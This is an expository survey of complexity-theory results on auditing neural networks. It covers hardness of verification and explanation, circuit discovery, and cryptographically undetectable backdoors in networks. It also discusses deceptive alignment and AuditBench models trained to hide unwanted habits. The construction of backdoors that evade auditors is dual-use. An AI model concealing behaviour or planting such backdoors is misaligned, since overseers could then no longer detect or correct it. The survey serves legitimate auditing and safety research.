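# Computational hardness results and the choice of methods for auditing AI models

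## What a model audit asks and what a hardness result says

A neural network computes its outputs using many numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs look right on a set of examples. Nobody chooses the weights one by one, so developers cannot tell from the design how the network will behave on a new input. That is one reason why developers, regulators and outside researchers audit AI models. Some theorems in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, show that no efficient method can answer auditors' questions for every network. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for the networks that companies train and sell.

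Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a network for approving loans. The bank can check the network's accuracy on past applications. Suppose it also gives an auditor the complete weights and asks whether any application, however unusual, would get a loan that the bank ought to refuse. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, studied questions of this kind, which ask whether any input in an allowed range leads to an output in a given range. They proved that, unless a very widely held conjecture is false, no efficient method answers correctly for every network, even for networks with just one layer. Two auditors may accept this theorem and still disagree about what it means for their work. One may take it as a reason to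 stop certifying that models are free of such faults. The other may reply that the networks in the proof are built to encode logic puzzles, and that the theorem implies nothing about a loan model trained on ordinary data.

### What the auditor is looking for

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model that seems well behaved has hidden objectives or behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a set of 56 language models for testing audit methods. They trained each model to have one of 14 unwanted habits and not to admit it when asked. Some of the habits, such as flattery, show up in many replies. Others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may surface only in specific contexts. These are closest to the hidden behaviours that the theorems are about, which a model shows only in circumstances that ordinary testing does not reach.

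The behaviour's trigger is the input or circumstance that sets it off. The behaviour is a backdoor if somebody put it into the model on purpose and knows the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one particular input and the same almost everywhere else. The defender then has to recognise that input when it arrives.

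A model could, however, have a hidden behaviour that nobody planted. In the hypothesised case of deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. Any sign that training is over might trigger the change, and nobody would know in advance which sign. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess because they wanted results that carry over to more capable models that "might competently hide misalignment". But people planted the habits in all 56 models, so these models can represent deceptively aligned ones only by analogy.

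How much an auditor can do depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add grey-box access, which covers partial views of the internals, and outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Their case against purely black-box audits rests partly on the number of possible inputs. An application form with 100 yes-or-no boxes can be filled in 2^100 ways, about 10^30, and trying a billion of them every second would take some 40 trillion years. Testers have to guess which inputs to try, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such guesses are an unreliable way to find backdoors.

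White-box access to a network's weights gives an auditor everything that determines the network's behaviour on a given input. The remaining difficulty is the time it takes to work out what that information implies, and hardness theorems about white-box auditors concern only that time. Outside-the-box access can change the problem itself, because training records may contain information that would take too long to extract from the weights, or that the weights do not contain at all.

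### Polynomial time, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size *n* of the problem. They call it efficient if the number of steps stays below some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^*n*. Adding one box to the loan form doubles the number of possible applications, whereas doubling the size of a task that takes *n*² steps only quadruples the work.

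Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that the line between polynomial and exponential time is crude. An algorithm that takes *n*^10000 steps counts as efficient and one that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps does not, although the second would be much faster in practice. He defends the convention because polynomial algorithms have mostly turned out to be the usable ones. Efficiency in this sense is a minimum requirement for a practical audit, but does not guarantee one. On a network with a trillion weights, an *n*³-step algorithm would need 10^36 steps, which is out of reach for any existing computer.

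The class P contains the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, whether or not anyone can find that evidence quickly. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long time to assemble but is easy to check once finished. Similarly, if someone gave the bank's auditor a bad application, the auditor could confirm it by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange instead use a record of which of the network's internal units are switched on as evidence, because an input made of real numbers might take too many digits to write down. Given that record, the rest of the problem is a set of linear inequalities, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. However, a network with *k* such units has up to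 2^*k* records to try.

A problem is in the class coNP if its "no" answers have short evidence. One example is checking the claim that no application gets a wrongful loan. A single bad application refutes the claim, but nobody knows a way to prove it that is always much shorter than going through the cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* gives an example from logic: to show that a formula with *n* variables is true for all values of those variables, one has to cover 2^*n* assignments, and it is far from obvious that a shortcut exists.

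Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that NP and coNP differ. If they do, then whatever quickly checkable form of proof auditors choose, some harmless networks will have no short proof that they are harmless. Auditors who find a bad behaviour can present evidence that anyone can check, but they may have no comparable evidence that a harmless network is harmless.

Theorists show that a problem is hard by translating another problem into it. This translation, called a reduction, efficiently turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, so a fast method for B would also give a fast method for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

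Sälzer and Lange repair an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. They start from 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold together. Each condition holds when at least one of three simple statements about true-or-false variables is true. They build a network with one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and units that output 1 when a condition holds. Extra units enforce that every input is 0 or 1. The final sum equals the number of conditions exactly when the inputs satisfy them all. A method that could quickly audit every network of this kind could therefore quickly solve every 3SAT problem, and with it every problem in NP.

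The conclusion that no efficient audit exists also depends on the unproven conjecture that P and NP differ. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume it is true, because otherwise any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently could also be solved efficiently.

### Three kinds of hardness claim

A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves every instance of it. Most instances may still be easy. Mole uses the video game Tetris as an example. Certain questions about how many lines a player can complete are NP-hard. The proof translates logic problems into sequences of blocks constructed to be hard, and it doesn't show whether the random sequences that players meet are hard too. The theorem about the bank's question is also a worst-case result, as are the newer results collected in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026).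 One of these concerns simple properties of a restricted class of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The paper uses these results to argue against hopes for a general procedure that certifies alignment, but grants that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

A problem is hard on average if no efficient algorithm solves most instances drawn from a stated distribution, which fixes how likely each instance is. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) therefore studies pairs of a problem and a distribution. Mean running time is a poor test of efficiency on average because it can depend too much on the machine. Suppose an algorithm takes *n*² steps on every input of *n* bits except one, on which it takes 2^*n*. If all inputs are equally likely, its mean running time is polynomial, but on a machine that squares every running time the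 mean becomes exponential. The paper adopts Leonid Levin's definition, which allows long runs but requires the chance of a run longer than *T* steps to be at most a polynomial in *n* divided by *T*^*c*, for some constant *c* above zero.

Bogdanov and Trevisan also distinguish algorithms that are always right but sometimes slow from those that are always fast but sometimes wrong. The difference matters in practice for the bank because an auditor who reports "not finished" has at least given a warning.

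A cryptographic assumption is an unproved but widely trusted claim that a particular problem is hard on average. Worst-case hardness is too weak for cryptography, since a code that resisted attack only for a few unusual keys would protect almost nobody. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that every cryptographic task requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute on a random input and hard to reverse. They also say it is an open question whether one-way functions would exist even if P and NP differ, so relying on a cryptographic assumption generally takes more trust than relying on a worst-case one. Theorems based on cryptographic assumptions show that anyone who could efficiently detect the hidden behaviour could also solve the problem assumed to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove such theorems for backdoors, against black-box auditors in general and against white-box auditors for certain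 simple kinds of network.

### Average over which networks

How hard factoring is depends heavily on the distribution of the numbers. A large whole number picked at random is even half the time, and 2 is then an obvious factor. Cryptographers want numbers that are hard to factor, so they multiply two large primes, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor the results on an ordinary computer.

Cryptographic theorems about backdoors have the same structure. They are average-case statements about networks that an adversary generates using a procedure with secret random choices. The conclusion is average-case even when the underlying assumption is worst-case, as in a white-box construction that Goldwasser and colleagues base on lattice problems (problems about regular grids of points).

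The common objection that real models are average cases, not worst cases, has some force against a purely worst-case theorem. It has none against a cryptographic theorem unless the objector names a distribution, because the average case is hard on the adversary's distribution. Nor is the average case necessarily easier than the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a single distribution on which any NP problem that is easy on average is also easy in the worst case.

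"Average" real models could mean the networks that an honest company trains on ordinary data, or those that a supplier with something to gain delivers to a bank. The phrase could also mean models trained by a process that penalises misbehaviour only when overseers catch it. Such training could favour models that are good at concealment. Evidence that one of these populations is easy to audit may not apply to the others.

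*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) disputes the "only worst-case" reply. It cites pseudorandom functions, which have a short secret key and produce outputs that no efficient observer can tell from random noise. The paper correctly says that these functions are hard to learn on average, but the average is over secret keys, so by itself it has no bearing on trained networks. The paper also argues that optimisation for coherence pushes models away from simple representations and towards ones that no efficient method can learn. If that argument succeeded, it would extend the hardness result to trained networks. But the findings it cites, of misalignment that is covert or depends on context, don't establish this, since a network can misbehave in rare contexts and still be easy to read.

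### Where the positions part

Some researchers look for methods that would work on any network, and use the theorems to learn what help such methods need or how far they must narrow their goal. Others hold that networks trained in practice have enough structure for efficient methods to succeed, even though the general problem is hard. A third group thinks the auditor should have a different task. Goldwasser and colleagues, for instance, call for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them, such as having the supplier prove that it ran the agreed training procedure.

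Researchers disagree about whether trained networks are hard instances, and no theorem about an adversary's networks can settle this. They also disagree about what auditing experiments show, because planting a behaviour and then finding it tests a method on only one particular distribution of models. They disagree, too, about how reliable an audit must be. A method that fails on one network in a thousand may be reliable enough for a bank when the supplier is honest, but of little use when the supplier can choose which network to deliver. How to divide research effort between the approaches depends on the answers to these questions.

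## Theorems on the difficulty of explaining a given network

Explaining a network's output takes more work than computing it, because an explanation is a claim about many inputs or many parts of the network. Several theorems show how hard explanation can be even when nobody has tried to hide anything, whereas the cryptographic results on backdoors assume an adversary.

### A formula written as a network

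Take three true-or-false variables and the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A threshold unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1, or "fires", if the sum reaches a set level. Three such units can check the three bracketed conditions, which logicians call clauses:

- Unit 1 fires if a + b ≥ 1.
- Unit 2 fires if c − a ≥ 0, which fails only when a is 1 and c is 0.
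- Unit 3 fires if −b − c ≥ −1, which fails only when b and c are both 1.

An output unit adds the three results and fires if the sum is at least 3.

| a b c | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** |
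| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The output fires on 2 of the 8 inputs, 010 and 101, and these are exactly the values that make the formula true.

The same construction turns any formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses into a network with *n* inputs, *m* hidden units and one output. Building the network takes little longer than reading the formula. Deciding whether any input makes the output fire is therefore as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any values of the variables make a formula true.

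The example is easy because it is small and because each clause has only two parts. A two-part clause can be read as an implication: if a then c, if c then not b, if not b then a. Following the chain shows that a and c must be equal and b must be their opposite, which leaves two solutions. The same method solves any formula with two-part clauses in polynomial time. When a clause has three parts, the implication ends in a choice (if a, then c or d), and each choice can double the number of cases to follow. That version is 3SAT, the NP-complete problem from which Sälzer and Lange started. In the network, the only change is that each clause unit has three inputs instead of two.

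Modern networks mostly use other units, such as the ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The argument still holds. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives weights that make ReLU units compute "and" and "not", which can be combined to build any formula. For "and" with *n* inputs, every weight is 1 and the unit subtracts *n* − 1 from the sum, so it outputs 1 only if all the inputs are 1.

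### Questions about a single decision

Barceló and colleagues used this translation to study questions about why a model gave a particular answer. A bank customer whose loan application a model has rejected might ask three of them:

- *Minimum change required:* could I have got the loan by changing at most *k* answers on the form?
- *Minimum sufficient reason:* are there *k* of my answers that guarantee a rejection, whatever the other answers are?
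- *Count completions:* if I keep some of my answers, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a loan?

The small network above gives an example of each. It doesn't fire on the input 111, but changing b to 0 makes it fire, so the minimum change is one value. The values a = 1 and b = 1 are a sufficient reason for the output 0, since c then makes no difference. No single value is enough, because the network fires on 101, which shares a = 1 and c = 1 with 111, and on 010, which shares b = 1. If b stays at 1, the network fires on one of the four completions.

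Barceló and colleagues worked out the complexity of these queries, and of checking a proposed sufficient reason, for three kinds of model. The first is the perceptron, which has no hidden layer and compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The second is the free binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which no path repeats a question. Decision trees are a special case. The third is a multilayer network of ReLU units.

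| Query | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The minimum change is easy to find for a perceptron because each feature's contribution does not depend on the other features. One can rank the features by how strongly they support the current decision and flip them in that order until the decision changes. Hidden layers let features interact, and the hardness proof for multilayer networks uses these interactions to encode a problem called vertex cover. Suppose a city wants to post at most *k* guards at road junctions so that every road has a guard at one or both ends. Each junction becomes an input, each road between junctions u and v becomes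 the clause (u or v), and the network fires when every clause is true. It does not fire when all the inputs are 0, and changing at most *k* inputs can make it fire if and only if *k* guards are enough. Setting every input to 1 makes it fire, since a guard at every junction covers every road, but finding the fewest changes that would make it fire is NP-hard.

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could get the answer to any NP problem in one step. Finding a small sufficient reason has this form because one has to choose a set of features and then check that no values of the other features change the output. The check alone is coNP-complete, so an auditor who is given a short explanation of a decision by a developer may have no efficient way to confirm it.

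The class #P consists of counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. Counting the inputs that make a network fire is hard even for perceptrons, but only if the weights can be very large numbers, and an efficient algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. For multilayer networks, Barceló and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. An estimate within 10 per cent of the true count would be zero exactly when the count is zero, so it would reveal whether the network ever fires.

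Estimating the *share* of inputs that make a network fire is much easier. An auditor can do this for any network, to within about one percentage point, by running it on 10,000 random inputs. This would expose a fault that affects a tenth of all loan applications, but it would almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs in one in 10^30 possible applications.

All these hardness results hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. To compare shallow networks with deep ones, Barceló and colleagues use parameterised complexity, which studies whether the exponential part of a problem's running time depends only on a quantity that stays small in practice. Finding a vertex cover with *k* guards, for example, takes about 2^*k* steps times the size of the map, so a search for ten guards is feasible even in a large city. Barceló and colleagues show that the minimum-change query is strictly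 easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, given limits on the precision of the weights and an unproven assumption about the parameterised complexity classes.

They do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, which usually concerns human understanding. A decision diagram with a million nodes allows fast answers to most of these queries, but nobody could understand it by reading it.

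### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Researchers who study the inside of a network often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that produces some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, formalised many versions of this search for multilayer networks. A *sufficient circuit* reproduces the network's output when all the other neurons are removed. The *ablation* problem is to find a few neurons whose removal changes the output, and the *clamping* problem is to find a few that change it when held at a fixed value. The *patching* problem is to find a few neurons whose activations, when copied from a run on one input into runs on others, make those runs produce the first run's output.

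All four problems are NP-complete for circuits of limited size, even when the circuit only has to work on given inputs. For sufficient circuits, one proof uses the problem of finding *k* people in a group who all know each other. The network has one input, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair of acquaintances, and an output. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are, and the output needs *k*(*k* − 1)/2 active pair neurons. With *k* = 3, a sufficient circuit of 8 neurons (three people, three pairs, the input and the output) exists exactly when three people all know each other.

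This network's only input is either 0 or 1, so an auditor could learn everything it does from two runs. It is still hard to find the smallest set of neurons responsible. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a hidden behaviour may not need that set, so the theorem matters less to them than to a researcher who wants a concise account of the mechanism.

Finding a sufficient circuit remains hard even when the search is limited to small circuits. A network with 10,000 neurons has more than 10^61 sets of 20 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues show that, if a standard conjecture holds, no algorithm for finding sufficient circuits can run in time that is exponential in the circuit's size but polynomial in the network's size. This remains true even if the network also has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights and biases.

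Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation for the smallest sufficient circuit, and for the corresponding ablation, clamping and patching problems. No efficient method always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, and none can get arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. The second result still allows a method that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as necessary, which might be good enough for an audit. They also rule out efficient algorithms that are wrong in only a small number of cases, but they count cases across all possible networks, not just those that training produces.

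Finding a sufficient circuit that reproduces the output on every possible input is harder still, and is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Adolfi and colleagues use this gap to explain part of what other researchers have called interpretability illusions, where a circuit matches the model on a test set but fails on other inputs. This is a serious limitation for auditors, because a circuit that accounts for a model's ordinary replies may leave out the neurons that a trigger would activate. However, the version for given inputs is in NP, so auditors can translate it into a satisfiability problem and use existing solvers, which often do well in practice.

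Some less ambitious queries are tractable. In a *quasi-minimal* sufficient circuit, the researcher knows at least one neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour, but other neurons may be superfluous. The researcher can find such a circuit by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues give efficient algorithms for quasi-minimal circuits and for a similar version of patching, but only for given inputs. They suggest that a popular automated method, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The method deletes components whose removal has little effect. If they are right, that would explain why it often finds something informative but can also return circuits with unnecessary parts.

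Another tractable query is to find neurons that are strongly active on every input in one set and weakly active on every input in another. The auditor runs the network on both sets and compares the activations. But to find the neurons behind a hidden behaviour this way, the auditor already needs examples of inputs that trigger it. Checking robustness, meaning whether the output stays the same whichever *k* neurons are removed from a chosen set, is coNP-complete in general but feasible when the chosen set is small.

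### When only realistic inputs count

An obvious objection to the results on sufficient reasons and minimum changes is that they include unrealistic inputs. A bank doesn't care what its model would do with an application from a two-year-old with forty years of work experience. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied explanations that have to hold only on inputs from the data distribution. They add a second model, the context indicator, which outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for others. A sufficient reason then has to guarantee the decision only for completions that the indicator labels realistic, and a minimum change has to lead to an input that it labels realistic.

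The restriction can make explanation harder. Suppose a decision tree outputs 0 on the input 000 and 1 on everything else. Without an indicator, the minimum change from 000 is one, since flipping any feature changes the output. If the indicator is the three-clause network from the start of this section, the only acceptable inputs are 010 and 101, so finding the minimum change requires finding values that satisfy the formula. With a large formula instead, explaining this trivial tree becomes as hard as satisfiability.

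Amir and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, an explanation restricted to realistic inputs is at least as hard to compute as the same kind of explanation for the indicator that identifies those inputs. When the indicator is a neural network, finding the minimum change goes from polynomial time to NP-complete for both perceptrons and decision diagrams, and finding the minimum sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both. If the classifier is already a multilayer network, the complexity class stays the same.

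The minimum-change query is NP-complete for a perceptron even when the indicator is also a perceptron. One perceptron can check only that a sum is large enough or that it is small enough, but two together can require it to equal an exact target. Deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to such a target is a classic NP-complete problem.

These in-distribution theorems restrict the inputs but not the networks, and Amir and colleagues describe their analysis as worst-case. The classifier and the indicator can still be any models of their kinds, including ones built to encode a formula. The result is therefore evidence that ignoring absurd inputs is not enough to make explanation easy in general. Trained networks may still be easier to explain than artificial ones, and the boundary around realistic loan applications may be much simpler than the indicators in the proofs.

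An auditor could instead settle for a finite list of realistic inputs. Running the network on each one is enough to find the smallest change within the list or to check a proposed sufficient reason against it. But this is close to ordinary testing and would miss any trigger not on the list.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) restricts the networks by controlling how they are trained. A classifier called Arthur sees only a small piece of each image. One feature selector, Merlin, picks pieces that help Arthur name the right class, and another, Morgana, picks pieces meant to mislead him. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the piece and may answer "Don't know!". Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on an arbitrary code, such as sea for boats and sky for islands, even though pictures of either contain both sea and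 sky. Morgana could then make Arthur mistake a boat for an island by sending him the sky from a picture of a boat.

Wäldchen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much information the chosen pieces carry about the class. They calculate it from how often Arthur succeeds with Merlin and how often Morgana fools him, both of which can be measured on test data. The bound depends on Morgana being strong enough relative to Merlin, and it weakens when features spread over many images in one class are concentrated in a few images of the other. They tested it on small datasets. The guarantee applies to classifiers trained in this way, so it would not help an auditor who receives a finished network from someone else.

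The table below sets the main hardness results beside restrictions or weaker questions that avoid them.

| Query | Networks covered | Exact or approximate | Result | Relaxation that escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output ever fire? | Threshold networks with one hidden layer | Exact | NP-complete | Allow only two-part clauses |
| Can *k* changes to the input alter the output? | Multilayer networks | Exact | NP-complete | Use a perceptron or decision diagram |
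| Do *k* features guarantee the output? | Multilayer networks | Exact | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Use a perceptron |
| Is a proposed reason sufficient? | Multilayer networks | Exact | coNP-complete | Use a perceptron or decision diagram |
| How many inputs make the output fire? | Multilayer networks | Both | #P-complete; no efficient approximation within a chosen percentage of the count, on standard assumptions | Estimate the share by random sampling |
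| Which small circuit reproduces the output on one input? | Multilayer networks | Both | NP-complete; no efficient approximation arbitrarily close to the smallest size | Accept a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Which small circuit reproduces the output on every input? | Multilayer networks | Both | Σ₂ᵖ-complete; same limits on approximation | Ask about one input and accept a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Which few neurons carry the output over when patched? | Multilayer networks | Both | NP-complete for given inputs; same limits on approximation | Accept quasi-minimal patching |
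| Does the output survive the removal of any *k* neurons from a set? | Multilayer networks | Exact | coNP-complete for one input | Keep the set small |
| Can *k* changes alter the output if only realistic inputs count? | Perceptrons and decision diagrams, with a neural network as indicator | Exact | NP-complete | Check a finite list of inputs |

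## Theorems on behaviour hidden by an adversary

A dishonest supplier can deliberately choose a network in which a particular fault is hard to find. The theorems about this case differ considerably in which networks they cover and what the auditor can see.

### What undetectable means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor relative to an honest training procedure, such as the one the bank ordered for its loan model. The backdoor consists of two additional algorithms. The first trains a model and produces a secret key, and the second uses the key to alter an input slightly so that the model's answer flips. On a loan form, the alteration might change only the last digits of the amount requested. The supplier could sell such alterations to customers whom the bank should refuse.

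The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the supplier's models from honestly trained ones, whatever data the bank provides. If an auditor's test flags 3 per cent of honest models, it must also flag almost exactly 3 per cent of backdoored models. The difference between the two rates must shrink faster than 1/*n*^*c* for every constant *c* as the security parameter *n* (roughly, the length of the key) grows. The backdoored models must therefore be about as accurate as honest ones, since an accuracy test would otherwise expose them. An auditor can still reject every model of the kind in question, but this fails the honest suppliers too.

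The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. If one-way functions exist, then for each procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient black-box auditor can detect. Anyone who trusts encryption already assumes that one-way functions exist, and so has to accept this result. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that customers who have seen altered applications cannot use them to work out new ones.

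White-box access helps only in part. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the weights, so an auditor may well notice that the network contains something odd. But even with the weights, no efficient method can find an input on which the backdoored model gives a different output from the original. The auditor could therefore have good grounds for refusing the model but be unable to show the bank an application on which the backdoor changes the decision.

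Their white-box theorem is much narrower, covering networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed during training. With cosine units, the backdoor is undetectable if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. With ReLU units, the proof relies on the average-case hardness of planted clique, the problem of finding a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random social network. In both versions, the auditor may inspect the weights, the training data and even the random numbers that the supplier claims to have used.

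The supplier in this theorem runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in generating the random numbers. A proof that the supplier followed the training procedure would therefore protect the bank only if it also covered the source of the randomness. The theorem also limits certificates of robustness. If there were an honest procedure of this type whose models always kept the same answer after a small change to the input, any efficient test that certified those models would also have to certify the backdoored ones, in which a small change can flip the answer on any input.

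Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box construction as a proof of concept. Developers normally go on to adjust all the layers by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive this. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about the networks that companies sell, but it does show that full access to the weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor.

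### More kinds of network, and obfuscation

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to some deep networks. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and it must compress the input into fewer numbers. The later layers can take any form as long as they neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The fault also differs in kind, since it lets the key holder find, for any input, a quite different one that gets almost the same output. This might help someone get a forbidden item past a filter.

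Even an auditor with unlimited time cannot reliably tell these backdoored models from honest ones. If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the two populations of models differ by only about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Most honest networks of this kind therefore contain such pairs too, but the honest trainer doesn't know any and, on standard cryptographic assumptions, cannot find one efficiently. The dishonest supplier gains knowledge of a pair, and studying the weights cannot establish whether a supplier has that knowledge.

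Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. People without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than the supplier's own. The tampering therefore gives the supplier no real advantage, even though nobody can detect it.

Theorists have turned to a stronger tool, the indistinguishability obfuscator, to cover networks trained by any method. This is an efficient algorithm that rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two equally long programs give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell from the rewritten version which of the two was the original. For example, one program might approve a loan if income minus debts is at least 20,000, and another if debts plus 20,000 are no more than income. The rewritten version would give no usable clue to which formula the programmer chose.

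This guarantee alone does not hide a backdoor, because a backdoored program and a clean one disagree on some inputs. Proofs have to combine obfuscation with other cryptographic tools. Cryptographers have built obfuscators from well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider these obfuscators far from practical.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses obfuscation to construct backdoors that are white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whatever the training method. The result requires honest suppliers to obfuscate their networks too, perhaps to protect trade secrets. If they deliver ordinary weights, an obfuscated network would stand out and the bank could refuse it.

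### A game about one input

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu wrote *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley. The paper gives the defender an easier task than judging a whole model, which the 2022 theorems show can be infeasible. The defender has to judge only one input, at the moment of use. For the bank, catching each bad application as it arrives would be enough, provided that the supplier cannot change the model again afterwards.

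The game concerns a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. It has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
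4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function and can draw more random inputs to run it on. Guessing wins half the time.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that differ on a single input and use either as the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which it had used. For a similar reason, the attacker must choose *f* before learning the trigger. Suppose each model in a class approves exactly one application. An attacker that already knew the trigger could let *f* be the model that approves it and let *f*\* approve some other application picked at random, in effect removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. In both cases the defender would almost always see a model that approves one application,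 together with an unrelated application that it rejects.

### How rare the difference has to be

With no limit on computing time, the result depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "approve if income is at least *t*" have VC dimension 1. They can approve or reject any single income, but none can approve the lower of two incomes and reject the higher. Rules that approve incomes between two limits have VC dimension 2, since none can approve the lowest and highest of three incomes while rejecting the middle one.

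Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of functions with VC dimension *d*, some defence wins with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε. Against any defence, an attacker can limit this probability to the larger of 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2 and one half. If *d* = 1,000 and the functions differ on at most one input in a million, the best defence therefore wins between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent of the time. If they may differ on one input in a thousand, an attacker can limit every defence to about 50 per cent.

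The winning defence is to train new models to imitate the suspect one. In the one-in-a-million case, the defender labels 200,000 random inputs with the suspect model's answers, trains a model on them, and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect model's, the defender rejects the input.

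This works because each batch has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which the backdoor makes *f* and *f*\* differ, so most of the predictors learn only from answers that the original would also have given. A much larger batch would probably include some altered answers, and a much smaller one would make the predictor too inaccurate.

### Defenders with limited time

The predictor in that proof takes exponential time, but an efficient substitute exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a rule that is very probably almost right. Christiano and colleagues show that efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defence if ε is small enough.

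Defence can also be possible for a class of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. One such class exists in an idealised setting where every program can consult a shared random table. Any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor to insert and the defender can accept every input.

The result for general programs is negative. Boolean circuits, which combine "and", "or" and "not" gates, are essentially as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing against polynomial-size circuits, even when the two circuits disagree on just one of the 2^*n* possible inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win in that case, because ε is far smaller than 1/*d*, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

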